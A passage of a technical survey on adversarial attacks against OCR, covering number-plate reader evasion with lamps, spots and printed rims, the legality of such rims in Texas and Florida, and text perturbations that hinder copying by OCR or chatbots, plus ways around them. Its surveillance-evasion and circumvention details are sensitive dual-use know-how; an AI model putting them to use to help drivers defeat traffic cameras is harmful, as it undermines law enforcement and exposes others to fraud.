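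The effect of flipping pixels depends on their exact positions. Suppose the software shrinks an image by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels into one and applying a mid-grey threshold. A black pixel added to a white block leaves the block 75% white, so it vanishes. At the edge of a stroke, a block may already hold two black and two white pixels, so a single flip decides its colour. Some of the changes would survive, but a reading that depends on a dozen exact pixels could easily revert to the true amount or change to a third one.

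An attacker who plants a backdoor has more freedom. The patch has to survive the reader's preprocessing, but the attacker can put the training images through the same steps and choose a patch that survives them. The attacker can also reuse the patch on each new document without further computation.

The three attacks also differ in whether a clerk can detect them by comparing the text with the page. The clerk will notice that 401 has become 701, however well the attacker hid the change in the image, but will miss an invisible character. A program that lists character codes would find that character immediately.

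## Attacks on number-plate readers in the physical world

Song and Shmatikov scanned one printed word, which lay flat at a fixed distance under even light. A number-plate camera photographs a moving car from changing distances and angles, in sunshine, at dusk and at night. Plates are therefore a harder test of whether altered text still causes misreadings outside a computer. Some drivers also have a motive to alter their plates, such as avoiding tolls or entering a car park under somebody else's registration.

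A plate reader works in two main stages. A detector draws a box around the plate and gives it a confidence score, and a recogniser then reads the text inside the box. An attacker can try to make the detector miss the plate or the recogniser misread it.

Misleading a plate reader is fairly easy when the attacker can edit the image file. *Adversarial attacks on license plate recognition systems* (2020) altered digital images to mislead HyperLPR, a popular open-source reader for Chinese plates, and found that Baidu's plate reader also misread some of them. A driver can alter only the plate or the car around it, because someone else's camera produces the image file.

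### Averaging over many views

A pattern on a plate has to survive the distortions of printing as well as changes in light, distance and angle that the driver cannot control. Early adversarial images lost much of their effect when printed and photographed, according to Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*. They credit Athalye and colleagues with expectation over transformation (EOT), which became the standard remedy.

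Let $T$ be one possible combination of changes, such as a certain rotation, size and brightness, and let $\mathcal T$ be the range of combinations that the attacker expects. Instead of minimising the loss on a single image, the attacker minimises its average:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{T\sim\mathcal T}\big[L(f(T(x+\delta)),\,t')\big]\approx\min_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)),\,t'\big)$$

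At each step, the program draws $n$ random combinations, applies them to the altered image, and averages the $n$ gradients. Song and Shmatikov used a narrow case of this method when they averaged over several image sizes.

The averaging removes fine detail that works only in one exact position. Suppose an attack relies on alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide. If the camera's view shifts by one pixel, each light stripe falls where a dark one was, and the gradients from the two positions largely cancel. A broad dark patch covers nearly the same pixels in both views, so its gradients add together and the patch remains. The resulting attack therefore has larger, more visible shapes.

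EOT makes an adversarial image robust only to the changes the attacker simulates. Purnekar and colleagues found that simulating the usual rotations and colour shifts was not enough to fool a classifier that identifies which printer produced a page, because reprinting the altered page restored the printer's traces. They trained neural networks to imitate printing and scanning and added these to the simulation.

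In a later demonstration, Purnekar (2026) used this combination against a plate detector, leaving the characters untouched. The attack succeeded on every digital image, but on printed plates its success rate fell to 63.15% when any colour was allowed and 65% when only brightness could change. The number of physical trials may have been small, since 12 successes out of 19 would give the 63.15% figure. The changes were also large, with a typical pixel change of about 8% of the full range for brightness alone and 17% for colour, as calculated for this report from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

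### Spots of light

Covering or marking a number plate is illegal in many places, so Zha, Meng and colleagues shone lamps on one instead (*RoLMA*, 2019). They attacked HyperLPR, which they describe as a convolutional network followed by gated recurrent units, with 84 possible characters.

They described each spot of light by its colour, centre, radius and brightness. At a distance $d$ from the centre, the brightness is

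$$b(d)=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the light and $\sigma$ how quickly it fades. Success rose little beyond five spots, so they used five. If each spot has three colour values, two coordinates, a radius and a value of $\sigma$, the attack has 35 numbers to adjust. An attack on pixels has thousands, but a lamp cannot reproduce most of the patterns that they allow.

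During the search, the program randomly changed the brightness, size and rotation of the image to imitate different lighting, distances and camera angles. The targeted attack minimised the CTC loss for the chosen number plus a penalty for the characters that still had to change. The untargeted attack pushed a character towards the reader's second most likely prediction, and sometimes accepted a step that gave a worse result to avoid getting stuck. It also required the reader's confidence in the wrong number to be at least 75%.

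On 1,000 photographed plates and 1,000 computer-generated ones, the targeted attack succeeded 89.15% of the time and the untargeted attack 97.3%. Zha and colleagues also tested random spots on the same 2,000 images, a control that many studies of OCR attacks lack. Only 1.9% of the images with random spots deceived the plate reader, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect.

These tests used simulated light. For the physical test, the researchers fitted lamps to a car and adjusted them until the plate resembled the digital image. They then filmed the stationary car while walking around it, two to three metres away. They filmed from up to 30 degrees to either side, and for one of the two videos they pointed the camera down at 45 degrees. HyperLPR misread 843 of 922 frames, or 91.43%.

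That figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the frames come from two minutes of video of one parked car and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Zha and colleagues discarded another 678 frames as blurred. They counted any misreading as a success, although in all six examples they give, the reader returned the same wrong number, with a 2 in place of a B. They report no results for a car driving past, which is the case that matters for a toll or a speed camera.

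They also showed people 20 of their adversarial images. In 101 valid questionnaires, 93.56% of participants could read the plates. Most of those who noticed the spots thought they came from the plate's own lamp or natural light. The survey used generated images, so it doesn't show how the lamps on the car would look to somebody standing behind it.

### Spots that imitate mud

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Spot Evasion Attacks*, imitated dirt. They fixed the colour and size of a spot in advance and searched only for the best place to put it. If $M(a,b)$ is a mask that equals 1 inside a spot at position $(a,b)$ and 0 elsewhere, and $s$ is the value of the spot's pixels, the attacker solves

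$$\max_{a,b}\ f_{y^*}\big(x\odot(1-M(a,b))+s\,M(a,b)\big)$$

where $f_{y^*}$ is the network's confidence in the wrong character $y^*$. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with ten random positions, keeps the more successful ones, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. To avoid needing access to the real system, Qian and colleagues ran the search on a substitute network that they had trained on 2,300 character images.

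This attack targets a reader that first cuts the plate into characters and then classifies each one with a convolutional network. The test used 60 images, ten for each of the letters A to F. A spot of 7 by 7 pixels, just over 2% of the character's area, caused a misreading in 93.33% of the images. A circular spot caused one in 90% and an elliptical spot in 86.67%.

Spots that brightened the image had the highest success rates. The darkest spots, which look more like mud, succeeded 75% of the time as squares and 66.67% as circles. Although Qian and colleagues call the attack targeted, they count any wrong letter as a success and recommend choosing whichever target is easiest. The paper doesn't make clear whether the rates are for HyperLPR or for the substitute.

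The best positions make sense to a person. To turn a D into a B, the search usually put the spot near the middle of the letter, where a B has its extra stroke. Spots placed where several successful positions overlapped often worked on other images of the same letter, with 63% success over about 220 images. A position that works across images is more likely to work with a different camera. Qian and colleagues proposed adding the spots to real plates, but they report no physical success rate and left light and shooting angle to later work. A reader trained on altered plates, like the Nepalese one in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks* (2023), might also be unaffected by the spots.

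### Any valid number will do

A driver who wants to avoid a fine can use any wrong number that looks real, but an output with a missing digit might send the picture to a human inspector. *On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples* (Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon, 2023) therefore adds a semi-targeted attack to the usual targeted and untargeted ones. The output can be any number from a chosen set, in this case every string of two Thai consonants and four digits except the true number.

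The attack on Tesseract uses only the reader's final text output. It keeps that output at the wrong number while moving the image closer to the clean plate. For the semi-targeted scenario, the attack was run for up to ten different wrong numbers, and a person picked the result that looked most like the original.

| Scenario | Success on 100 computer-generated plates |
|---|---|
| Targeted (one wrong number tried) | 70% |
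| Semi-targeted (ten tried, best one kept) | 91% |
| Untargeted | Defined but not measured |

According to Jiamsuchon and colleagues, their method always makes Tesseract return the wrong number, so an attack succeeded if participants could still read the true one. In the targeted attack, the changes were too heavy for this 30% of the time. If ten attempts on a plate each had an independent 70% chance of success, almost every plate would yield at least one success. Since 9% of plates yielded none, some plates must be harder to alter while keeping them readable, or the person choosing sometimes picked the wrong candidate.

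Ten attempts took less than two hours on a desktop computer. But the study used only image files, with no printing and no camera, so it is better evidence for the choice of goal than for a threat to real traffic cameras. A driver would also struggle to query a police camera repeatedly.

### A printed rim around the plate

*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) presents SPAR, a printed border that sits behind the unaltered plate and shows around its edges. The idea of a rim came from earlier work that had tested it physically on a single image. SPAR attacks both stages of fast-alpr, an open-source system in which a YOLO detector finds the plate and a small transformer network reads it.

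The detector's box decides what the recogniser receives. A rim outside the box can't influence the reading, so the attack rewards the detector for drawing a box large enough to include the rim, while also lowering its confidence. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a plate that the detector misses never reaches the recogniser. The complete objective is

$$\frac{L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{OCR}}}{2}+\zeta\,L_{\text{TV}}$$

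where $L_{\text{det}}$ covers the box and its confidence, $L_{\text{OCR}}$ pulls the text towards a wrong number, and $L_{\text{TV}}$ is a smoothness penalty with weight $\zeta$. Kalidasu and Ganapathy optimised one rim for disruption, with a random number as its target, and another for impersonation, with a number that differed from the true one in two characters.

View-aware training used 240 of 300 photographs of one car, all with the corners of the plate marked. The four corners determine a homography, the mapping that turns a flat rectangle into the slanted shape it has in a photograph. At every step, the program used this mapping to insert the current rim into each picture at the right size and angle, with some random darkening, and passed the gradient back through it. Like EOT, this averages the loss over many views, but the views come from real photographs.

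The smoothness penalty, called total variation, is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\frac1N\sum_{(p,q)}(P_p-P_q)^2$$

The sum covers all $N$ pairs of adjacent pixels in the pattern $P$. With black as 0 and white as 1, a checkerboard of 100 by 100 pixels scores 1. A pattern of the same size that is black on one side and white on the other scores about 0.005. Large shapes with few edges therefore score much lower than fine noise, and they also print more accurately.

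The finished rims contained shapes resembling "w", "3", "M" and East Asian characters, which nobody had put there deliberately. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest that a fine pattern fails because the distance between its pixels changes with the camera angle, so the optimisation produces a coarser one. A recogniser responds to coarse shapes mainly when they look like strokes, because it learned to read from strokes, so the rim adds false text beside the plate. This account is plausible and fits the position of Qian's spots, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not trace the effect inside the network.

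Removing either the smoothness penalty or view-aware training weakened the attack in digital tests. Without the penalty, correct readings nearly doubled and impersonation almost disappeared. Without view-aware training, correct readings slightly more than doubled and successful impersonations fell by 70%. Judging from the published percentages, even these weaker rims left correct readings more than 40% lower than with no rim. A rim with an arbitrary busy pattern might also prevent some correct readings, but the study did not test one as a control.

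### What the rim did outdoors

The physical tests used the same car in daylight, at dusk and at night. A phone camera photographed it from 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, and a drone took pictures from higher angles in full sun. The table compares the results with those of the digital tests. "Fewer correct readings" is relative to the same plate without a rim, so if the system read 80 of 100 clean images correctly, a reduction of 60% would leave 32.

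| Test | Disruption: fewer correct readings | Impersonation: fewer correct readings | Impersonation: chosen number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 72.5% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Physical, all conditions | 49.2% | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| Physical, best light | 60.0% (full sun) | – | 17.8% (dusk) |

The best impersonation rate probably represents 16 photographs, since the phone tests covered about 90 positions in each kind of light. Viewing angle had little effect on the attack. Distance had more, but it also strongly affected the reader without a rim.

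The disruption rim helped the plate reader in the dark when the camera used a flash. Correct readings rose by 35% and missed plates fell by 44%. The plate reflected the flash while the paper rim stayed dark, so the text stood out, and the rim had been designed to produce a larger box around the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy call this a partial success that reflective material could complete. For now, the rim fails in an important condition, because many plate cameras supply their own light at night. The researchers did not test infrared cameras.

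A camera that takes several pictures of a passing car gives the software several chances to read the plate. If each picture had an independent 40% chance of a correct reading, five pictures would produce at least one correct reading 92% of the time. Real frames are far from independent, and the software would still have to work out which reading to trust, but an attack that halves the success rate per picture doesn't reliably prevent the plate from being read.

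SPAR is a white-box attack on one open-source system, and it was designed for one plate on one car. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim it would work on others. They withheld their software and chose not to try commercial readers. Their main concern is how little expertise the attack took. Commercial coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested view-aware training and the smoothness penalty, and the total cost was under $100.

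A second 2026 study, *CIAplates* by Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, focused more on commercial systems. It used digital number plates, which show the registration on an electronic display, so an attacker who controls the display can change the pattern at will. The researchers report that attacks in physical tests succeeded against OpenALPR, Plate Recognizer and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with changes to less than 6.2% of the plate. They also found practical countermeasures.

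### Street tests and the law

Hobbyists have tried to hide whole cars. Carscoops (2026) reports that the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a pattern from noRecognition, a maker of adversarial clothing, and drove it in front of a Flock Safety camera. The camera still detected the car. It stopped recording only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. This was a test of vehicle detection, shown in one video without error rates.

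The musician Benn Jordan tried a less conspicuous plate decal with small dots. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* reports that people can still read the number but the software skips the plate.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas. The Texas Transportation Code's *Wrong, Fictitious, Altered, or Obscured License Plate* (2026) makes it an offence to display "a license plate that" has one of several listed faults. They say that a border outside the plate is not a coating, a covering, or an attached sticker or insignia. They rely on three court decisions about plate frames. One held that a frame is not an "insignia", and the other two held that a frame can be illegal if it covers part of the text, which the rim does not.

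Those decisions date from 2002 to 2007. Texas added the present section to its Transportation Code in 2011 and last amended it in 2023, so the courts were interpreting earlier wording. As Kalidasu and Ganapathy describe them, the rulings also dealt with ordinary frames, and a judge might take a different view of a border designed to defeat a camera. Zha and colleagues' lamps would more likely be illegal there, since the Texas section names illuminated devices that interfere with reading.

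The argument is harder to make under Florida's wording. The Florida Statutes' *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates* (2024) forbids attaching material "onto or around any license plate" if it interferes with detecting or recording the plate. A rim behind the plate is still material around it, and if it works, it interferes with detection. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) raised a knowing violation from a traffic infraction to a misdemeanour.

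The same act created a separate offence for devices meant to obscure a plate, in force since October 1, 2025. Drivers worried about ordinary dealer frames, and the state's highway safety department issued guidance in December. Kerner (2025), in *Obscured License Plates*, quotes the ban on interfering with the ability to record a plate's "primary features", which include its number. According to WFSU (2025), the department allows a frame to cover the writing at the bottom of the plate, and some at the top if police can still identify the state. An ordinary frame is therefore allowed, but not a decal or rim that stops a camera from reading the number, even if a police officer can still read it.

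## Perturbations that protect text from machine reading

Some publishers want text that people can read but software cannot. A website that sells novels by the chapter loses money if a program can screenshot every page and convert the images to text, and a CAPTCHA is useless once a program can solve it. In these cases the publisher perturbs the image to stop an intruder from reading it with OCR software. Unlike a driver who puts a printed rim around a licence plate, the publisher controls every pixel that appears on the screen, but has to publish the image without knowing which OCR system the intruder will use.

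### Computed perturbations in CAPTCHAs

Once networks could read whole distorted strings, heavier clutter mostly made CAPTCHAs harder for people. In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019), Shi, Xu and colleagues tried adding computed perturbations instead. They built strings of four handwritten MNIST digits and trained several solvers, including three neural networks that each solved more than 95% of the unperturbed strings.

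Preprocessing largely reversed the effect of ordinary pixel attacks. An L-infinity attack reduced the success rate of the LeNet network from 95.87% to zero, but smoothing and binarising the images restored it to 94.15%.

Shi and colleagues altered the Fourier transform of the image, where changing one coefficient affects pixels everywhere. In one version of the method, the program finds the coefficient whose change most reduces the solver's confidence, alters it and its neighbours, and converts the result back into an image. It repeats this until the solver fails. A mask protects the low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes of the digits. The changes fall mainly on the edges of the strokes, which binarisation does not restore. The paper describes the central 8 by 8 block of the transform as the high-frequency part in one experiment and the low-frequency part in another, so it is unclear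 how many coefficients the method could change.

The changes could also be visible, as long as the digits stayed readable, because people expect a CAPTCHA to look odd.

| Reader | Normal strings solved | Altered strings solved |
|---|---|---|
| People, four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| People, six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| LeNet, no filtering | 95.9% | 0.01% at most |
| MaxoutNet, best filter plus binarisation | 95.3% (unfiltered) | up to 38.5% |
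| LeNet, trained on altered images made with other networks | 97.0% | 21–28% |
| LeNet, trained also on images made with the same network as the test images | 97.1% | 39–49% |

The human results come from 125 volunteers, about 90% of whom used smartphones. They took about as long to solve the altered strings as the normal ones, and two-thirds found the two kinds equally difficult. But everyone solved the normal strings first, so practice may have hidden some of the extra difficulty.

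The solvers' results depend heavily on the length of the string. Some of the published success rates are as low as 0.01%, which is less than the 0.03% that one solved string in the 3,000 tests would give. Shi and colleagues therefore probably calculated the rates by raising the accuracy on single digits to the fourth power. If so, a network with a 38.5% success rate on strings read 79% of single digits correctly. With six digits, its success rate would fall to 24%, while people managed 82%.

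Even 24% is 2,400 times the limit of one success in 10,000 that Microsoft set for its CAPTCHA in 2005. Shi and colleagues argue that a solver's owner would not know how a website had made its images and could not easily collect training data, but every visitor can download the images, and people can label them. The solver in the last row of the table approximates one trained on such a collection, and it solved nearly half of the strings in the worst case. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) also accepts that solvers can use general defences against adversarial examples.

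The test strings were easier than most real CAPTCHAs because they used only ten possible characters, while CAPTCHAs that also include letters have dozens. A larger alphabet and crowded characters might make the perturbation more effective, but would also make the text harder for people to read. No perturbation stops an intruder who pays people to solve the images, a problem that Shi and colleagues left for future work.

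### One pattern behind any text

A publisher has many more words to protect than a CAPTCHA designer, and customers who will not tolerate ugly pages. Earlier protective methods computed a new perturbation for each image. For example, *Text's Armor* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the area around the text in a photograph, which disrupts software that replaces the words. A separate perturbation for every page of a large website would take a great deal of computation, and a page would need another one if a reader enlarged the letters.

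In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) put a pale pattern behind the text without changing the letters. The pattern is a square of 30 by 30 pixels, repeated across the page. It targets the text detector, because a line that the detector misses never reaches the recogniser.

Many detectors estimate, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to text. Let $F(x)_{ij}$ be this probability for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. The pattern $p$ has $s$ pixels on each side, and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 on the background and 0 on the letters. The main part of the objective is

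$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\frac1{hw}\sum_{i,j}F\big(M\odot u+(1-M)\odot x\big)_{ij}^2\Big],\qquad u_{ij}=p_{\,i\bmod s,\;j\bmod s}$$

The second formula uses the remainder after dividing by $s$ to repeat the pattern every $s$ pixels, so the tiles fill a page of any size. The first formula replaces the background of each training page with these tiles and lowers the probability of text, averaged over many pages.

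A further term penalises differences between the detector's internal features for the finished page and those for the empty pattern. This is meant to stop the pattern from relying on quirks of one detector's final layers. Deng and colleagues switch the term on only after the pattern has reached a certain darkness, because the optimisation could otherwise satisfy it by leaving the background blank.

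The pattern works with different texts because it is not optimised for particular words. Deng and colleagues trained it on 516 screenshots of English pages, randomly resizing the text to imitate different font sizes and then the whole image to imitate zooming. Tiling the pattern also makes it work on partial screenshots, since any reasonably large crop contains many complete copies. In examples from four news websites, the detector missed most of the text over the pattern and found most of the text elsewhere, including in languages absent from the training pages.

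Recall is the share of the true text that a detector finds. With a pattern 9% darker than white on average, the recall of CRAFT, the detector used for training, fell to 3.9% of its value on the clean page. With a pattern 6% darker than white, it fell only to 20.9%. Very small letters were harder to hide.

Rescaling and compression weakened the protection without removing it. When Deng and colleagues shrank the screenshots to 60% of their size, CRAFT's recall rose to about 29% of the clean value. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised it to 20.9%. With a darker background, averaging 12% darkness, the figure for shrunken screenshots was about 6%, but Deng and colleagues considered text on such a background unpleasant to read. They based this on their own examples and report no test with readers. A 12% average is also slightly more than their stated limit of 30 grey levels per pixel allows, so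 the darker pattern presumably used a higher limit.

### Detectors the pattern was not made for

The publisher's choice of CRAFT for training is unlikely to affect which detector a copier uses. In 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues retested the method on 100 generated pages in *Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection via Template-based Underpainting*, which also presents a version that carries a hidden message. The table gives each detector's recall as a percentage of its recall on clean pages, at an average darkness of 9%, so lower numbers mean better protection.

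| Detector | Original method, 2023 test | Original method, 2026 test | Version with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (used for training) | 4% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| PAN++ | 8% or 38% | 44% | 57% |
| PSENet | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 75% | 68% |
| DBNet | 83% | 78% | 77% |

Deng and colleagues' paper gives both figures for PAN++ under the same settings. The higher one is closer to the later result.

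CRAFT finds almost nothing on the protected pages, while the other four find between 44% and 78% of their usual text in the later test. Even EasyOCR, which is based on CRAFT, finds three-quarters of its usual text. Recall alone understates the damage to DBNet, which also marks large empty areas as text. Its precision, the share of detected text that is real, fell to about a quarter of the clean value. A recogniser may then turn parts of the background into stray characters, which anyone copying the text would have to remove.

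Deng and colleagues saw the same mixture of errors in two commercial services, Aliyun and Baidu. Both located most of the characters but made many spelling mistakes, and Baidu also read blank areas as text. Deng and colleagues reported individual examples without error rates. Such errors may be useful to a publisher even if most of the words are recognised correctly, because a pirated novel full of misspellings is harder to sell.

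Yan and colleagues tested their version on WeChat OCR, QQ OCR and ChatGPT-4o, and consider it effective against real systems. But WeChat OCR is built on DBNet, so their version is more likely to add clutter to its output than to make it miss text.

A message hidden in the background provides a second line of protection. It uses two trained tiles, one for 0 and one for 1, arranged in an 8 by 8 grid to spell a 64-bit number. The website can give each customer a different number. Software finds the grid in a leaked screenshot by looking for the symmetry created by mirrored copies, then decides each bit by majority vote across all the copies. It recovered every bit from undamaged images. The number helps to identify someone who shares the screenshot, but not someone who shares only the extracted text, because the characters carry no trace of the background.

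### Patterns that alternate on the screen

A pattern that stays on screen has to be pale enough for people to read the text through it. In *ProTegO* (2023), He, Chen and colleagues avoided this restriction by rapidly alternating two complementary patterns. The eye blends the two, while a screenshot captures only one.

Suppose the page background has a grey value of 240. One pattern darkens a pixel to 225, and the complementary pattern brightens it to 255. If the two alternate fast enough, a person sees their average, 240, and the page looks plain. A screenshot captures only one of the patterns, so the pixel is either 225 or 255. The background cannot be pure white, because a white pixel cannot be brightened.

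These patterns resemble text and are meant to mislead the recogniser, whereas Deng and colleagues' tiles mainly hide text from the detector. The same set of patterns can be reused on many pages. The code by He and colleagues uses variants of the fast gradient sign method, including one designed to improve transfer between models.

They measured visual quality and how often recognisers of different architectures failed, and report a high protection rate, higher than that of earlier methods. They also consider the method feasible against commercial services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Apple and Xiaomi. Seven services make a broader test than two, though all are versions from 2023 or earlier.

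The alternation also leaves an obvious way around the method. Averaging two screenshots that catch opposite patterns recovers the plain page, just as the eye does. Someone copying the text could take a dozen screenshots of each page, or photograph the screen with a phone, using an exposure long enough to blend the frames. The method also needs a fast display, since a slow one would flicker, and it cannot protect a printed page.

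### Exam questions and chatbots

By 2025, someone copying text could paste a screenshot into a chatbot. Teachers had a particular reason to worry, because students could get exam questions answered even when the website disabled copying. In *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh tested several visual disguises on ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. They designed the disguises by hand instead of computing perturbations, so the results do not show how the tiled or alternating patterns would perform.

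| Text style | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Ease of reading for people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Mildly distorted font | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Heavily distorted font | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Shifting colours | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Moving lines | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Blur except near the cursor | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4 |

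All the accuracies are approximate, and the paper doesn't report how many text samples were used or how many people rated them. Its discussion also contradicts the table in places. For example, it puts every chatbot's accuracy at about 90% for moving lines. But the differences between readers are large. A student whose chatbot fails on the mildly distorted font can use another one, and Gemini had little trouble reading even the font that people found difficult.

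The blur defeated all four. Its strength at a distance $d$ from the cursor is

$$B(d)=\beta\Big(1-e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the maximum blur and $\sigma$ sets the width of the clear area. The blur is 39% of the maximum at a distance of $\sigma$ and 86% at $2\sigma$. A person reads by moving the cursor along the line.

Nguyen and colleagues call this defence future-proof because no single screenshot contains the whole text. A person given only that screenshot could not read the whole text either, so it is not an adversarial example. A program that can take screenshots can usually move the cursor too, so it can capture the page piece by piece and join the clear parts. The blur still slows copying, which may be enough to deter a student who has only minutes to answer a question.

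### What the copier can still do

Publishers of protected text, like CAPTCHA designers, have to choose a perturbation before an attacker chooses an OCR system to read it. The attacker can save the page and try a new system every year, and needs only one to work.

The copier can also clean the image. Deng and colleagues limit their pattern to 30 grey levels, so its darkest possible pixel has a value of 225. Binarisation at 128 would turn the background white and leave black letters almost untouched. Yan and colleagues allow 100 levels, but their darkest possible pixel, at 155, would also turn white. Coloured pictures or very pale text would complicate this, but most pages of a novel contain neither. The pattern keeps text readable by leaving the letters intact, so a simple filter can recover them. Deng and colleagues tested rescaling and JPEG compression but report no test with binarisation.

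Retyping defeats every method, but it takes longer for longer texts. At 40 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes about 42 hours and a 60-word exam question takes 90 seconds. Protection that only slows copying is therefore more useful to the novel's publisher than to the examiner.

These perturbations may harm blind readers more than people trying to copy the text. Screen readers, which read a page aloud or convert it to braille, normally take the words from the page's code. If a website delivers its text only as a picture, screen readers must use OCR, which the perturbation is designed to defeat. The website could keep the words in the code and use the pattern as a background, but then a copying program may be able to extract them without OCR. CAPTCHA designers faced the same problem and often offered an audio version, which gave solvers a second target. Blurring the text except around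 the mouse pointer does not help readers who cannot see the pointer.

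## Attacks on transformer and vision-language document readers, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots that can answer an exam question from a screenshot belong to a newer family of readers, built on the transformer. This kind of network turns its input into a sequence of vectors, and in each layer every vector takes in information from the others, a step called self-attention. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, its new value is

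$$h_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vh_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(\frac{(Qh_i)\cdot(Kh_j)}{\sqrt d}\Big)$$

Training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector $Qh_i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each $i$, as in RARE's attention decoder. CRNN needs its LSTMs to pass context along the line, but unrestricted self-attention lets a pixel in one corner of a page affect the vectors for the opposite corner after a single layer.

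### What each new reader removes

TrOCR (2021) reads one line of text at a time. *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022) describes how it resizes the line to 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches. An encoder converts the patches into vectors, and a decoder that began as a language model writes the text as tokens (words or pieces of words). TrOCR has no convolutional layers, LSTMs or CTC, but other software must first find and crop the line. *Transformer-based HTR for Historical Documents* (2022) reports character error rates on IAM, a collection of handwritten English, of 3.42% for the middle-sized version and 2.89% for the largest.

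When a long line of 48 characters is resized, each patch is about two characters wide but covers only a twenty-fourth of the line's height. No patch contains a whole letter, so the encoder has to assemble each letter from a column of patches.

*OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (2021) presents Donut, a single network that goes from the page image to the answer without producing a transcript. OCR errors therefore can't pass to a second program, but a clerk has no transcript to compare with the page.

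In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) describe a reader that transcribes a whole page without separate models for finding and recognising text. The encoder splits a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches. Its first part mostly limits self-attention to small windows, which saves memory. A compressor then reduces the 4,096 patch vectors to 256, and the second part applies self-attention across the page. A language model with 3 billion parameters, about 570 million of them active at a time, writes the text.

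Each of the 256 vectors represents a 64-by-64-pixel square, which on a dense page contains parts of several lines. Wei and colleagues report 97% accuracy when the page has fewer than ten text tokens per vector, and about 60% at twenty.

Some of that accuracy comes from guessing from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when the meaning of words and sentences was scrambled so that context no longer helped. Older pipelines were much less affected. The pages were not adversarial, since the correct transcription was itself nonsense, but an invoice amount is also hard to guess from context. A decoder that cannot read the amount may well write a plausible one, whereas a CRNN would be more likely to produce garbled characters.

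*MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) partly returns to the old design. Its model first finds the text blocks, tables and formulas on a thumbnail of 1,036 by 1,036 pixels, then crops these regions from the original page and reads each at full resolution. The same 1.2-billion-parameter network does both jobs.

| Reader | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | Convolutional and recurrent layers, CTC | Other software finds and crops each line |
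| Donut | The OCR engine and its transcript | Resizing and padding of the page |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Separate models for detection and recognition | Resizing, or cutting a large page into tiles |
| MinerU2.5 | Specialised models for text, tables and formulas | Layout analysis before recognition |

### Small changes to handwriting

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked the smallest TrOCR model, which has 62 million parameters. They had white-box access and used the IAM test set, which contains 1,861 lines by 128 writers.

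At each position $t$ of the output, the decoder gives every token $k$ a score $F^t_k(x)$. One of their untargeted attacks is FGSM, applied to the sum of the token losses. Another adapts Carlini and Wagner's method:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\sum_t\max\Big(0,\;F^t_{L_t}(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne L_t}F^t_k(x+\delta)\Big)$$

where $L_t$ is the token that TrOCR originally wrote at position $t$. The sum reaches zero when some other token wins at every position.

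The third attack, DeepFool, estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer by treating the scores as linear. For a rival token $k$, it takes the step

$$r_t=\frac{|F^t_k-F^t_{L_t}|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=\nabla F^t_k-\nabla F^t_{L_t}$$

If the original token leads by 2 and $w$ has a norm of 4, the estimated distance is 0.5. Beerens and Higham took one step towards the second most likely token at each position and added the steps together.

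To compare the attacks fairly, Beerens and Higham rescaled every perturbation so that its L2 norm was the same fraction of the image's norm, up to about 0.01. Carlini and Wagner's method caused the most errors at small sizes. FGSM overtook it only once the character error rate was above 100%, and DeepFool was the weakest at every size. They explain that Carlini and Wagner's method meets its objective when the model predicts any other token, even one that shares most of its letters with the original, while FGSM keeps lowering the correct token's score.

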